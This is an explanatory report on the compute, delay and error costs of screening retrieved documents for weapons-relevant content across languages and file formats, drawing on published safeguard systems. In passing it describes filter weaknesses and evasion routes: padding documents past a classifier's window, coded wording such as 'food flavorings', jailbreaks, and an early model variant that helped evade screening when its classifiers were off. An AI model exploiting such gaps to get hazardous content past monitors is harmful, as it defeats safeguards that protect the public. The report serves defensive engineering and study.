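# The costs of extending retrieval hazard filters to more languages and file formats

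## What retrieval hazard filters do and what wider coverage means

A retrieval hazard filter is a classifier or rule that screens web pages, files and tool outputs for dangerous technical content before an AI model uses them. Such content could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems. The filter is part of a search-enabled assistant, a language model connected to a search engine and often to a browser. A filter that works well on English web pages may fail on a Korean thesis or a scanned table. Closing such gaps takes computing power and time, and a filter that covers more languages and formats also blocks more legitimate material by mistake.

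### One request, from query to answer

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an assistant to summarise recent research on botulinum toxin as a treatment for muscle spasms. The toxin is a licensed medicine and one of the most poisonous substances known, so the literature on it is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both legitimate research and causing harm. The assistant turns the question into search queries, and the search engine returns a list of titles, addresses and short extracts. The assistant opens a few results, such as a journal article on a web page, a scanned Japanese conference paper and a spreadsheet of supplementary data. Software converts each into text, or passes an image to a model that accepts images, and the result enters the model's context, which is the material it uses to produce its next step. The model may search several more times before it writes an answer.

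A developer can screen at any of these steps. Request screening examines what the user typed. Query screening can catch an assistant searching for something more specific than the user's wording. Result screening can use a simple rule to drop addresses on a blocklist. Document screening, the main job of a retrieval hazard filter, examines the opened page or file before the model receives it. Answer screening examines the model's draft before the user sees it.

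The checks use different information. A request filter has the pharmacist's wording but not the search results, and an innocent question can lead to a paper with production details. A document filter has the paper but may have no information about who wants it or why. An answer filter has the whole conversation, but by the time it runs, an agent (an assistant that takes actions as well as answering) may have used the page to write code or plan a purchase without repeating any of the text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges a related leak in which users could briefly see disallowed biological information in the agent's displayed steps, even when the system went on to block the final answer. OpenAI thought such fragments were unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

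### Why developers screen retrieved material

The 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance* tested removing hazardous passages from a model's training data. A model trained this way can still read the same information on a page it retrieves.

Tests of ChatGPT agent before its release offer some evidence that retrieval matters. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave the agent ten advanced biology questions that required a thorough literature search, some of them answerable only from a single publication. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. The agent answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On harder virology questions that did not depend on search, the agent did no better than o3. Two virologists who spent about ten hours probing the agent also found its citations and links more accurate than those of earlier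 models, which made obscure publications easier to reach. Ten questions is a tiny sample, but the pattern is what one would expect if the added capability came from finding and combining sources.

One objection to retrieval hazard filters is that the pages are public, so a determined person can open them without an assistant. OpenAI's own test with novices gives this objection some support. People with scientific training outside biology took quizzes on two biological agents, one quiz with search engines but no language model and the other with ChatGPT agent available. Average scores were 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it on one topic, and 37.8% and 36.9% on the other. The study had the statistical power to detect only a large effect, and participants used a pre-release version of the product, so the result does not isolate what retrieval contributes. Still, because the pages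 are public, the case for screening them has to rest on the assistant's ability to find, translate and assemble material that the user would otherwise miss. If so, obscure languages and awkward file formats may matter more than their share of traffic suggests.

Developers also screen web content for prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in a page to hijack the assistant. This is a separate problem from screening for dangerous science, because a page can contain either without the other. Test results for one therefore give little information about the other. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to injected instructions rose from 96.23% in the previous model to 99.79%, but this doesn't show whether anything would stop a hazardous protocol from entering the context.

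### Scores, thresholds and errors

Language models and most modern classifiers process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The computation needed to screen an item depends largely on how many tokens it contains. A classifier gives each item a score, for instance between 0 and 1, that rises with the estimated likelihood that the item is hazardous. The developer sets a threshold, and the filter withholds items that score above it, cuts passages from them or attaches a warning.

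The table shows invented results for a filter that screens 100,000 retrieved pages, of which 100 are hazardous.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous pages | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless pages | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All pages | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of hazardous items that the filter flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all screened items that are hazardous, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hazardous, here only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate.

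Precision depends heavily on the base rate. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If 1% of the pages were hazardous instead of 0.1%, the same filter would have a precision of about 48%, with no change in its recall or false positive rate. A precision figure measured on one stream of material therefore does not necessarily apply to another. Each added language is a new stream with its own base rate, and quite possibly its own recall and false positive rate at the old threshold.

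### The safeguards around ChatGPT agent

The fullest public description of a filter near the retrieval step dates from July 2025, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could research the web, operate a visual browser and run code. OpenAI barred the agent from certain websites associated with harmful or illicit activity and placed two automated checks against biological misuse around the model. A fast classifier first checked whether content was about biology. If it was, a slower monitor, which was a reasoning model, sorted it into a taxonomy of biological threats. The taxonomy distinguished weaponisation, which has hardly any legitimate use; high-risk dual-use work, such as practical help with modifying a self-replicating agent; and low-risk general explanation.

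The checks ran on all of the agent's traffic and scanned user messages, "external tool calls" and the final output. An external tool call could mean only the instruction that the agent sends out ("open this address"), or it could also include the text that comes back. OpenAI does not specify which, so the card does not establish that ChatGPT agent had a retrieval hazard filter in the full sense.

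The performance figures come from tests on prompts and model outputs, not retrieved pages. OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give at least 95% recall for biology-related content, then tested it on prompts and outputs that represented ordinary traffic. Recall was 96.0% and precision was 73.7%. OpenAI tested the monitor on a deliberately hard set of prompts and outputs labelled by biology experts, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. Recall was 83.8% and precision was 64.7%, so roughly a third of what the monitor flagged in that test was permissible. OpenAI said that it had knowingly favoured recall and that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

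Readers cannot calculate the false positive rate from these numbers, because OpenAI does not give the share of biology-related items in the test. The topic classifier's recall and precision imply that it flagged about 1.8% of the other traffic if that share was 5%, and about 8.6% if it was 20%. That nearly fivefold difference in unnecessary second checks matters a good deal when estimating the cost of a wider filter. The card also gives no breakdown by language for either classifier, although OpenAI did translate a set of expert-level questions to compare the agent's abilities across languages.

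OpenAI has kept the two-stage design for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It describes a topic classifier that covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, followed by a specially trained reasoning model that blocks high-risk responses. It has also added classifiers that read the model's internal activations (the numerical patterns inside the network as it runs) and pause the output when these suggest that harmful content is coming. The system scans "messages in the conversation", and the accompanying text refers to prompts and generations. Retrieved pages might count as messages, but OpenAI does not list them separately among the things it screens.

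OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that a separate monitor runs on all tool-using operation of Astra outside the company, at "significant compute cost". The monitor is meant to catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. It is not a hazard filter, but it shows that OpenAI will commit the compute needed for monitoring at that scale. The biological classifiers remained in place for the next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when those classifiers were switched off for testing, while every variant with full production safeguards refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request even without the classifiers. The test covered only request handling, but it shows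 why developers want layers of safeguards that can fail independently.

### A system that screens the references themselves

Academic work has addressed the document step in more depth. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, built DeepResearchGuard, which checks an automated research assistant at four stages: the user's input, the research plan, the references and the finished report. At the reference stage, a language model examines the address, title and content of every source, marks harmful sources as malicious, and rates each source for helpfulness, authority and timeliness. The system gives malicious sources the lowest score and a tag but still passes them to the component that writes the report. When the checking model has low confidence, the system asks a person to decide.

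References proved hard to screen. On a benchmark of 828 queries, the best of five underlying models, GPT-5, caught at least one malicious reference in 35% of cases and all of them in 33%. For the weakest, o4-mini, the figures were 12% and 11%. Huang and colleagues also added the checks one at a time to a system built on o4-mini. The input check raised the defence success rate, their overall measure of how well the system handled harmful queries, from 32.4% to 45.1%. Adding the reference check to the input and plan checks raised it only from 48.4% to 50.1%, while refusals of harmless queries rose from 6.5% to 6.8%.

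That small gain is weak evidence against document screening in general, because a check that misses most malicious references, and passes on even those it catches, can hardly contribute much. "Malicious" also covers more than dangerous technical content, since a harmful web address is enough. For the reference stage, the paper reports detection rates but no false positive rate, the figure that matters most to a scientist whose sources the system downgrades.

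### Three ways to broaden a filter

A filter's coverage is the set of languages and file formats in which it can judge content reliably. To add a language, a developer has to collect and label examples in it or translate documents before screening them. The developer also has to accept more errors in lower-resource languages, where training text is scarce.

To add a file format, the developer has to extract the content before any classifier can run. A scanned page needs character recognition, a recording needs transcription, and a spreadsheet needs a way to keep each number with its heading. Extraction adds computation and delay for every such file, and it can introduce errors. This coverage is needed in practice. ChatGPT agent, for example, could view pages through a visual browser, download images and datasets, and open files from a user's connected accounts. If the filter cannot read a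 format, the developer must either let all such files through, which makes recall zero for that format, or block them all, which makes the false positive rate 100%.

A filter can also take in more technical material within a language it already handles, such as laboratory protocols, genetic sequences or program code. This changes what counts as hazardous but does not widen coverage as just defined. It may require little extra computing, but the developer needs scarce experts to label the examples, and most of the additional documents the filter screens are ordinary science. A single file can require all three kinds of broadening. For example, a scanned Russian dissertation on virology needs character recognition, a classifier that works in Russian, and a definition of hazard precise enough to distinguish a dangerous method from a routine one.

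### What evidence is available

Little public information exists about filters on retrieved documents. OpenAI describes its safeguards in unusual detail, but its published tests use prompts, conversations and model outputs. DeepResearchGuard is a research prototype. Estimates of the costs of wider coverage must therefore rely on indirect evidence: error rates from request and answer filters, measurements of how many tokens different languages need, the price and speed of translation and text extraction, and tests of how safeguards treat legitimate scientific questions.

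Computing costs carry over fairly well from filtering requests to filtering retrieved documents, since a token costs the same to process in either, but error rates carry over poorly. A request is usually short and gives some sign of what the user wants, whereas a scientific paper may run to tens of thousands of tokens with one sensitive paragraph in the methods section. A filter that scores the paper in pieces has many chances to raise a false alarm, and one that scores it whole may miss the sensitive paragraph because most of the text is harmless.

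## Estimating compute and delay for more languages and file formats

A developer can estimate the cost of screening from four quantities: the number of documents an assistant opens in one task, the tokens in each document, the passes a classifier needs to get through them, and the cost of a pass. A pass is one run of the classifier over one stretch of text. With *D* documents, *k* passes per document and a cost of *c* per pass,

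screening cost = *D* × *k* × *c*

Covering more languages and file formats leaves *D* roughly unchanged but raises *k*, because many languages need more tokens than English for the same content. Files without machine-readable text also require compute to extract their text. The delays were measured on filters for short prompts and single images, so they apply less well to retrieved documents than the compute figures do.

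### Documents per task

According to Google's developer guide *Gemini Deep Research Agent*, a typical research task takes about 80 search queries, 250,000 input tokens and 60,000 output tokens, and costs $1 to $3. A more thorough version of the agent may use 160 queries and 900,000 input tokens, for $3 to $7.

The number of pages an agent opens varies widely between products. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which evaluates research agents against expert reports, counted 50 page reads per report for Claude and 5 for Gemini. Citations give another rough measure. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that OpenAI's research agent cited 41.2 web addresses per query and Gemini's cited 113.1, compared with 3.0 to 24.3 for ordinary models with search. Some of those addresses did not exist, so citation counts somewhat overstate how many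 pages the agents read.

Citations can also point to pages that the agent never opened. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) logged 18 runs each of an OpenAI and an Anthropic agent, and the searches returned about 100 source records per run. The Anthropic agent had a tool for fetching pages and never used it, yet its reports contained 961 citations. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026), all five systems whose browsing was visible cited mostly from search results. A filter that checked only opened pages would have checked nothing in those 18 Anthropic runs, so *D* has to include the text returned with search results.

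The examples below assume 40 documents of 10,000 tokens each in English. The total, 400,000 tokens, falls between Google's typical and thorough tasks. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports 1.22 tokens per English word, measured on GPT-5's tokenizer, so each document is about 8,200 words.

### Why some languages need more tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Designers usually build its vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur most often in a large sample of text. Common English words end up as one token, but a script that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into fragments, sometimes single bytes. The standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Khmer or Ethiopic character, so text in those scripts takes three tokens per character when it is split into bytes.

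*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens in professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. The table gives some of the results as multiples of the English count.

| Language | OpenAI o200k | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Mistral Tekken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
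| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.73 | 1.66 | 1.52 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

Across 124 translations, the median translation needed 1.69 to 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Part of the difference comes from the length of the text. The French translations were 18% longer in characters than the English originals, and the rest of the extra French tokens came from tokenizers splitting the text into smaller pieces.

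A filter's compute and delay depend on its own tokenizer, not the assistant's. Hindi takes more than three times as many tokens on Qwen3 as on Gemma 3, so the choice of base model can matter more than the choice of languages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open classifier for user prompts whose training data covers 46 languages, uses the later Qwen3.5, which Serval did not test. Developers should therefore count tokens by running a sample of real documents through the filter's own tokenizer. Ratios to English can also mislead when a tokenizer splits all text, including English, into small pieces. Claude's current tokenizer produced 84,000 tokens for the English sentences, while the others produced 52,000 to 54,000.

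Somide's measurements for African languages also depend on the tokenizer. Amharic took 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokenizer and 2.47 times as many on Gemma 4's. Bambara in the N'Ko script took about 9 times as many on both, because neither vocabulary contains much N'Ko. The ratio for a whole text is the same as the ratio per word only if both versions have the same number of words. Languages such as Zulu put into one word what English spreads over several, so the per-word ratio probably overstates how many more tokens they need. Somide and Serval both measured Wolof on OpenAI's tokenizer and got similar ratios, 1.52 and 1.62, though they used different texts.

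None of these sentences came from laboratory reports. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared three registers of text and, according to Somide, found nearly the same ranking of languages in each. This suggests the ranking may hold for scientific text, but the size of the gap could still differ. Formulas, gene names and reference lists look much the same in a Hindi paper as in an English one, which should lower the ratio.

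### Long documents and overlapping windows

A classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once. Cutting a long document off at that limit leaves the rest unchecked, so someone could evade the filter by putting harmless text at the front. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a sliding window, in which the classifier reads the text in overlapping windows and flags the whole input if any window looks unsafe. With 4,096-token windows that advance by 2,048 tokens, any passage of up to 2,048 tokens falls entirely inside at least one window.

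For a document of *N* tokens, a window of *W* and an advance of *S*, the number of passes is

*k* = 1 + ⌈(*N* − *W*) / *S*⌉

whenever *N* is larger than *W*, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 10,000-token document needs 1 + ⌈5,904 / 2,048⌉ = 4 passes. If another language needs 25,000 tokens for the same text, the count is 1 + ⌈20,904 / 2,048⌉ = 12. A factor of 2.5 is what Amharic shows on Gemma 4 and Khmer on Gemma 3.

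Because the windows overlap, the classifier reads most of the text twice. It processes *N* + (*k* − 1)(*W* − *S*) tokens, which is 16,144 for the English document and 47,528 for the longer version. A text with 2.5 times the tokens therefore costs almost three times as much to classify. Halving the overlap would save money, but the classifier would be more likely to miss a hazardous passage that straddles two windows.

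The developers trained HaloGuard on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens, so anyone who runs it on 4,096-token windows should first test its accuracy at that length. Windows of 1,024 tokens with a 512-token advance would be closer to its training. The English document would then need 19 passes instead of 4, but the total tokens processed would rise by only about a fifth because each pass is shorter. In a language that needs 2.5 times as many tokens as English, a 4,096-token window holds only as much content as about 1,640 tokens of English, so the classifier has less surrounding text from which to tell a safety warning from a recipe.

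### A multilingual classifier or translation first

A filter can judge a document in its original language, or translate it and apply an English classifier. Google charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model it markets for translation and simple data processing. For a rough comparison, this section uses these October 2026 list prices for both translation and classification. A developer who runs a small classifier on its own hardware would probably pay less.

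Classifying the 25,000-token document directly costs 1.4 cents, because the classifier reads 47,528 tokens. Translating it first costs about 3.7 cents in total: 0.75 cents to read the original, 2.5 cents to write 10,000 tokens of English and 0.5 cents to classify the translation. Writing the English accounts for most of that, so the total falls only slightly for languages that need fewer tokens. A French document, which needs roughly 1.4 times as many tokens as English, costs 0.7 cents to classify directly and 3.4 cents to translate and classify. At these prices, translating first is cheaper only when the original takes about ten times as many tokens as English. Khmer reaches that ratio on Mistral's tokenizer, but few languages reach it on any tokenizer.

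The multilingual classifier has a larger fixed cost because its developers need training examples in every language. The computing cost can be small. HaloGuard's two versions took 8 and 31 hours to train on a pair of H100 processors. Preparing the data took more work, with about 780,000 translated records to generate and check. But a developer pays for training data once, while translating documents during screening adds a cost for each one.

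Translation is also slower, because a model generates its output one token at a time. At an assumed 200 tokens per second, 10,000 tokens take 50 seconds. Splitting the document into sixteen parts and translating them in parallel cuts this to about three seconds, but risks inconsistent terms. A classifier can process all its windows in parallel because they don't depend on one another, so classifying the whole document takes little longer than a single pass.

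The reason to translate documents before classifying them is accuracy, because a developer may have a much better classifier in English than in Somali. A poor translation can cancel this advantage by losing the hazardous detail. If the translation keeps that detail in a share *t* of hazardous documents, and the English classifier has recall *r*, the two steps together have a recall of about *t* × *r*. If both are 90%, they catch 81% of hazardous documents, and a multilingual classifier with 85% recall would do better at the same false positive rate.

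There is reason to expect *t* to be lowest for the hazardous material a filter is meant to catch. When HaloGuard's developers translated harmful prompts for training, the translating models typically refused 5% to 20% of them, and more in lower-resource languages. Some models softened the request, and one repeated itself in over 27% of its Yoruba output. Checking the translations was also hard. In an Amharic trial, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. These were short prompts, not scientific papers, and a filter, unlike a training pipeline, can treat a refusal to translate as a warning sign. A softened translation gives no such sign. In a protocol, losing a single temperature or concentration could make a dangerous passage look like general background.

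HaloGuard flags far more harmless prompts in some language groups than in others, so direct classification is not necessarily safer than translating first. For most languages, though, it is faster and uses less compute, so translation is justified only where it measurably improves accuracy.

### Pages, scans and other files

A PDF exported from a word processor usually stores its text, which ordinary software can extract without a model. Assuming 0.05 seconds per page and 5 cents per processor-hour, extracting 1,000 pages costs less than a tenth of a cent. A scanned page is a picture, so the filter can either convert it to text with optical character recognition or use a vision model to classify the picture directly.

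Google's *Media resolution* lists a default of 560 tokens per PDF page for its current models. The table combines that figure with the Flash-Lite prices above and an assumed page of about 500 words, or 625 tokens in English. It assumes that a vision model does the character recognition by writing out the page; a specialised recognition service would have its own price. The figures for the text routes include classification with overlapping windows.

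| Route | English, per 1,000 pages | Language with 2.5 times the tokens, per 1,000 pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy out stored text, then classify | $0.30 | $0.89 |
| Recognise characters, then classify | $2.03 | $4.97 |
| Judge the page image directly | $0.17 | $0.17 |

Like translation, character recognition takes a lot of compute because the model has to write out every word. Judging the image directly avoids this, and the number of image tokens doesn't depend on the language, so a scanned Amharic page takes no more compute than an English one. Google advises that 560 tokens is enough for most documents and that 1,120 rarely improves recognition. A faint scan or a dense table might need 1,120, at twice the compute.

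Using one filter to judge text and images together takes the least compute, but this option also has the least evidence behind it. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter from NVIDIA. It accepts one image at a time, so multi-page documents are outside its scope, and forms, scanned pages and charts were its main source of false positives. A developer would have to test whether such a filter can detect one dangerous line in a page of small print.

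Spreadsheets lose their charts and formatting before classification starts because, according to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini processes PDFs visually but receives other file types as plain text. Large spreadsheets are also expensive to screen. A sheet of 10,000 rows and 10 columns, at an assumed four tokens per cell, contains 400,000 tokens and takes 195 passes. Screening it costs about 24 cents, more than screening forty English papers. Reading only the headings and a sample of rows would cost almost nothing, but the filter could miss a hazardous entry in a row it skipped.

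Supplementary files mainly increase the document count. An article with five attachments counts as six documents, and the filter has to unpack compressed archives before it can count the files inside. For audio, Google's transcription model costs about half a cent per minute, or 30 cents an hour. An hour of speech yields roughly 10,500 tokens of text, which the classifier can process for about half a cent. Sending the recording straight to Flash-Lite would take 90,000 tokens and cost under 3 cents, but its accuracy is uncertain, as it is for page images.

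### Delay

A blocking filter holds a document back until it reaches a verdict. A background filter lets the assistant read the document immediately, during screening, and interrupts the task if the document is hazardous. Background screening usually doesn't delay the user, but like an answer filter, it may reach a verdict only after an agent has acted on the text. Developers can combine the two by letting the model read at once but holding back its answer, and any action outside the system, until every verdict is in.

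HaloGuard's developers intend their sliding window mainly for background use and run a single window when the user is waiting. Singh and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter filter took 33 milliseconds to check a text prompt and 76 for a prompt with an image and text, running one request at a time. A 4,096-token window would probably take longer. At an assumed 100 milliseconds per window, 12 windows would take 1.2 seconds in sequence, or about 0.1 seconds in parallel if enough processors are free. Asking the filter to explain its reasoning adds more time because it has to generate the explanation.

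When an assistant opens several documents together and needs all of them before it continues, it waits as long as the slowest one takes. If nine web pages clear in 0.1 seconds each and a scan takes eight seconds, the assistant waits eight seconds. With *n* documents, each with probability *p* of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of documents are slow, about 40% of 10-document batches and 87% of 40-document batches contain at least one. Support for a rare format can therefore slow a large share of tasks, including those of users who work entirely in English.

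A time limit caps the wait, but the developer must then either pass or withhold any document the filter hasn't finished checking, as with a format the filter cannot read. The developer can also pay for speed. Google charges 1.8 times the standard price for priority service on the same Flash-Lite model, and half the standard price for batch jobs that can wait.

The tolerable delay depends on the product. People expect a chat reply within seconds, but Google's research agent runs in the background and finishes most tasks within 20 minutes, so users would hardly notice a few extra seconds there.

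### A worked bill for 40 documents

If all 40 documents are English text, each needs 4 passes, or 160 in total, and the classifier processes about 646,000 tokens. At $0.30 per million tokens, this costs 19 cents.

Suppose the same task draws on several languages and includes six 16-page scans, which the filter converts to text before classifying. The document mix, document lengths and token ratios are assumptions. The prices and the number of tokens per page image come from Google.

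| Documents | Number | Passes each | Classification | Character recognition | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English text | 20 | 4 | $0.097 | – | $0.097 |
| Text with 1.5 times the tokens | 10 | 7 | $0.082 | – | $0.082 |
| Text with 2.5 times the tokens | 4 | 12 | $0.057 | – | $0.057 |
| English scans | 4 | 4 | $0.019 | $0.111 | $0.130 |
| Scans with 2.5 times the tokens | 2 | 12 | $0.029 | $0.130 | $0.159 |
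| All documents | 40 | – | $0.284 | $0.241 | $0.525 |

The screening bill rises from 19 cents in the English case to 52 cents in the mixed case, and six scans account for more than half of it. The extra languages alone add 9 cents by raising the number of passes from 160 to 238. Google estimates that a typical research task costs $1 to $3, so screening would add 6% to 19% in the English case and 17% to 52% in the mixed case.

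The choice of method changes the total considerably. If a vision model judged the scanned pages directly, the mixed bill would fall to 25 cents. If the filter first translated all non-English content into English, it would rise to 78 cents. A cheaper classifier, at the $0.10 per million tokens Google charges for its older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, would cut the English bill to 6 cents but the mixed bill only to 34 cents, because character recognition would cost the same as before. A general-purpose model needs the screening policy in its instructions on every pass, and a 1,000-token policy would raise the English bill by a quarter. Staged screening, with a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one on what it flags, could lower all of these figures.

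The delay estimates assume that the agent opens the documents in eight rounds of five, that a blocking filter processes all windows and pages in parallel, and that character recognition produces 200 tokens per second for each page. The total delay is less than a second for the English task. An English scan takes about 3 seconds, and a scan in the token-heavy language takes about 8. If the agent opens the six scans in six different rounds, the mixed task is delayed by about 29 seconds. If it opens them in two rounds, with both token-heavy scans in the same round, the delay falls to about 12 seconds and the compute stays the same.

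## Reducing the cost with staged screening and stored results

Most retrieved documents are plainly harmless, and different users often retrieve the same ones. A developer can save compute by running a larger classifier only on documents that a simple check flags as suspicious, and by storing each verdict for reuse. The 40-document estimate includes neither saving, because it assumes that one classifier processes every document in full. Both methods save less in newly covered languages, where simple checks are less accurate and fewer users retrieve the same document.

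### The staged-screening formula

In staged screening, the escalation rate *e* is the share of documents that the cheap check passes on to the costlier one. If the cheap check costs *c*₁ and the costly one *c*₂, then

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit and the expensive one 50. If 2% of documents are escalated, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per document. If the cheap check is less reliable in newly covered languages and escalates 20% of documents there, those documents cost 11 units each. If they make up a tenth of traffic, the overall average rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 11 = 2.9 units, and they account for 38% of the total cost. Higher token counts can raise the average further. With overlapping windows, a text with 2.5 times the tokens costs about 2.9 times as much to classify. If that applies to both checks in the new languages, each document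 there costs about 32 units, and the overall average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 32 = 5 units.

*Escalate or Close* (2026), which tests two-tier screening of web traffic for attacks, gives a rule for when the costly check makes up most of the bill. It does so once it costs more than 1/*e* cheap checks, where *e* is the escalation rate. At a 2% escalation rate the threshold is 50 cheap checks, which is what the costly check costs in the example, so the two stages cost the same. At 20% the threshold is only 5, so a developer would save far more by lowering the escalation rate than by finding a cheaper first check.

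The escalation rate depends on the cheap check's recall *r*₁, its false positive rate *f*₁ and the base rate *b*:

*e* = *b* × *r*₁ + (1 − *b*) × *f*₁

If 0.1% of documents are hazardous and the first check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%, it escalates 2.1% of all documents, nearly all of them harmless. These false alarms use compute, but the second, more compute-intensive check can still clear them. A miss is more serious because the second check never receives the document. If the first check catches 95% of hazardous documents and the second catches 90% of those, the overall recall is 85.5%.

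Developers therefore set the cheap check's threshold low. They can also use two thresholds, so that the cheap check clears low scores, blocks high ones and escalates only those in between. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used this design to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system made fewer errors than the costly model alone when it escalated about 8% of prompts, although the error bars were wide. They also report a setting that beat the costly model at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which by the formula requires an escalation rate of about 2% or less. The escalation rate depends heavily on the width of the middle band. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives an example with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 escalates scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 escalates scores from 0 to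 0.30, which includes most harmless text.

Staging doesn't reduce the cost of extracting text, because both checks need the text. Character recognition made up 46% of the mixed bill in the 40-document example. For scans, a developer could have a vision model judge the page image first and run character recognition only on the pages it flags. At the prices used earlier and a 10% escalation rate, 1,000 English pages would cost about $0.37 instead of $2.03. This is worthwhile only if the vision model is accurate enough on small print.

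Staged screening shortens the typical delay more than the longest ones. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) timed staged screening in automated marking of educational assessments. With Gemini models, the median time fell from 9.1 seconds to 1.6, but the slowest 5% of decisions still took more than 14 seconds. If an assistant opens five documents at once, at least one will be escalated in about 10% of batches when the escalation rate is 2%, and in about 67% when it is 20%.

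### Anthropic's cost record

The most detailed published cost figures are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The results concern user prompts and model answers, not retrieved documents.

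*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Running both added an estimated 23.7% to the assistant's compute, based on per-token costs applied to a random sample of real queries. Across 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that Anthropic described as not statistically significant.

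Those figures are for rules about chemical weapons alone. With the broader set of weapons rules, the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. An earlier prototype, which its developers tuned to resist attack almost regardless of the drawbacks, refused about 44% of traffic. The refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the rules and thresholds a developer chooses, and covering more technical subjects can raise it even when the languages stay the same.

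*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design in three steps. The first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it. An answer about "food flavorings" seems harmless until the classifier also has the prompt that made the phrase a code for chemical reagents. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to process the output.

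The next step was staged screening. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. The first classifier accounted for about 77% of the total cost, which matches the formula: 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.10 × 1) = 77%. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer, better-optimised second-stage classifier would have cut the cost threefold without staging, so staging itself cut it by a further factor of about two.

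Finally, they put a linear activation probe in the first stage. It multiplies the assistant's internal activations by learned weights and adds the results to give a harmfulness score. It needs no second language model because the assistant has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. It escalated 5.5% of traffic. The final score combined the probe's result with the second classifier's.

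The table gives compute relative to the classifiers of the older design, not relative to the assistant.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%. Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In the table, the drop is only about a third, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

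Neither paper splits its main cost or refusal results by language. Sharma and colleagues translated some training examples, so the classifiers were trained on other languages, but readers can infer little about any one language from the overall averages. A language with 1% of traffic could have an escalation rate of 50% and contribute only half a percentage point to the 5.5% average.

Probes are also harder to apply to retrieved documents. They add almost no computation because the assistant processes the text anyway, so the document is already in the model's context when the probe scores it. A developer could still act before the model writes anything. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a system that scores text as the model processes it and produces a result before the answer begins. On a 122-billion-parameter model, it added 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time. It flagged 3.7% to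 5.1% of ordinary harmless text prompts, which would be roughly its escalation rate as a first stage.

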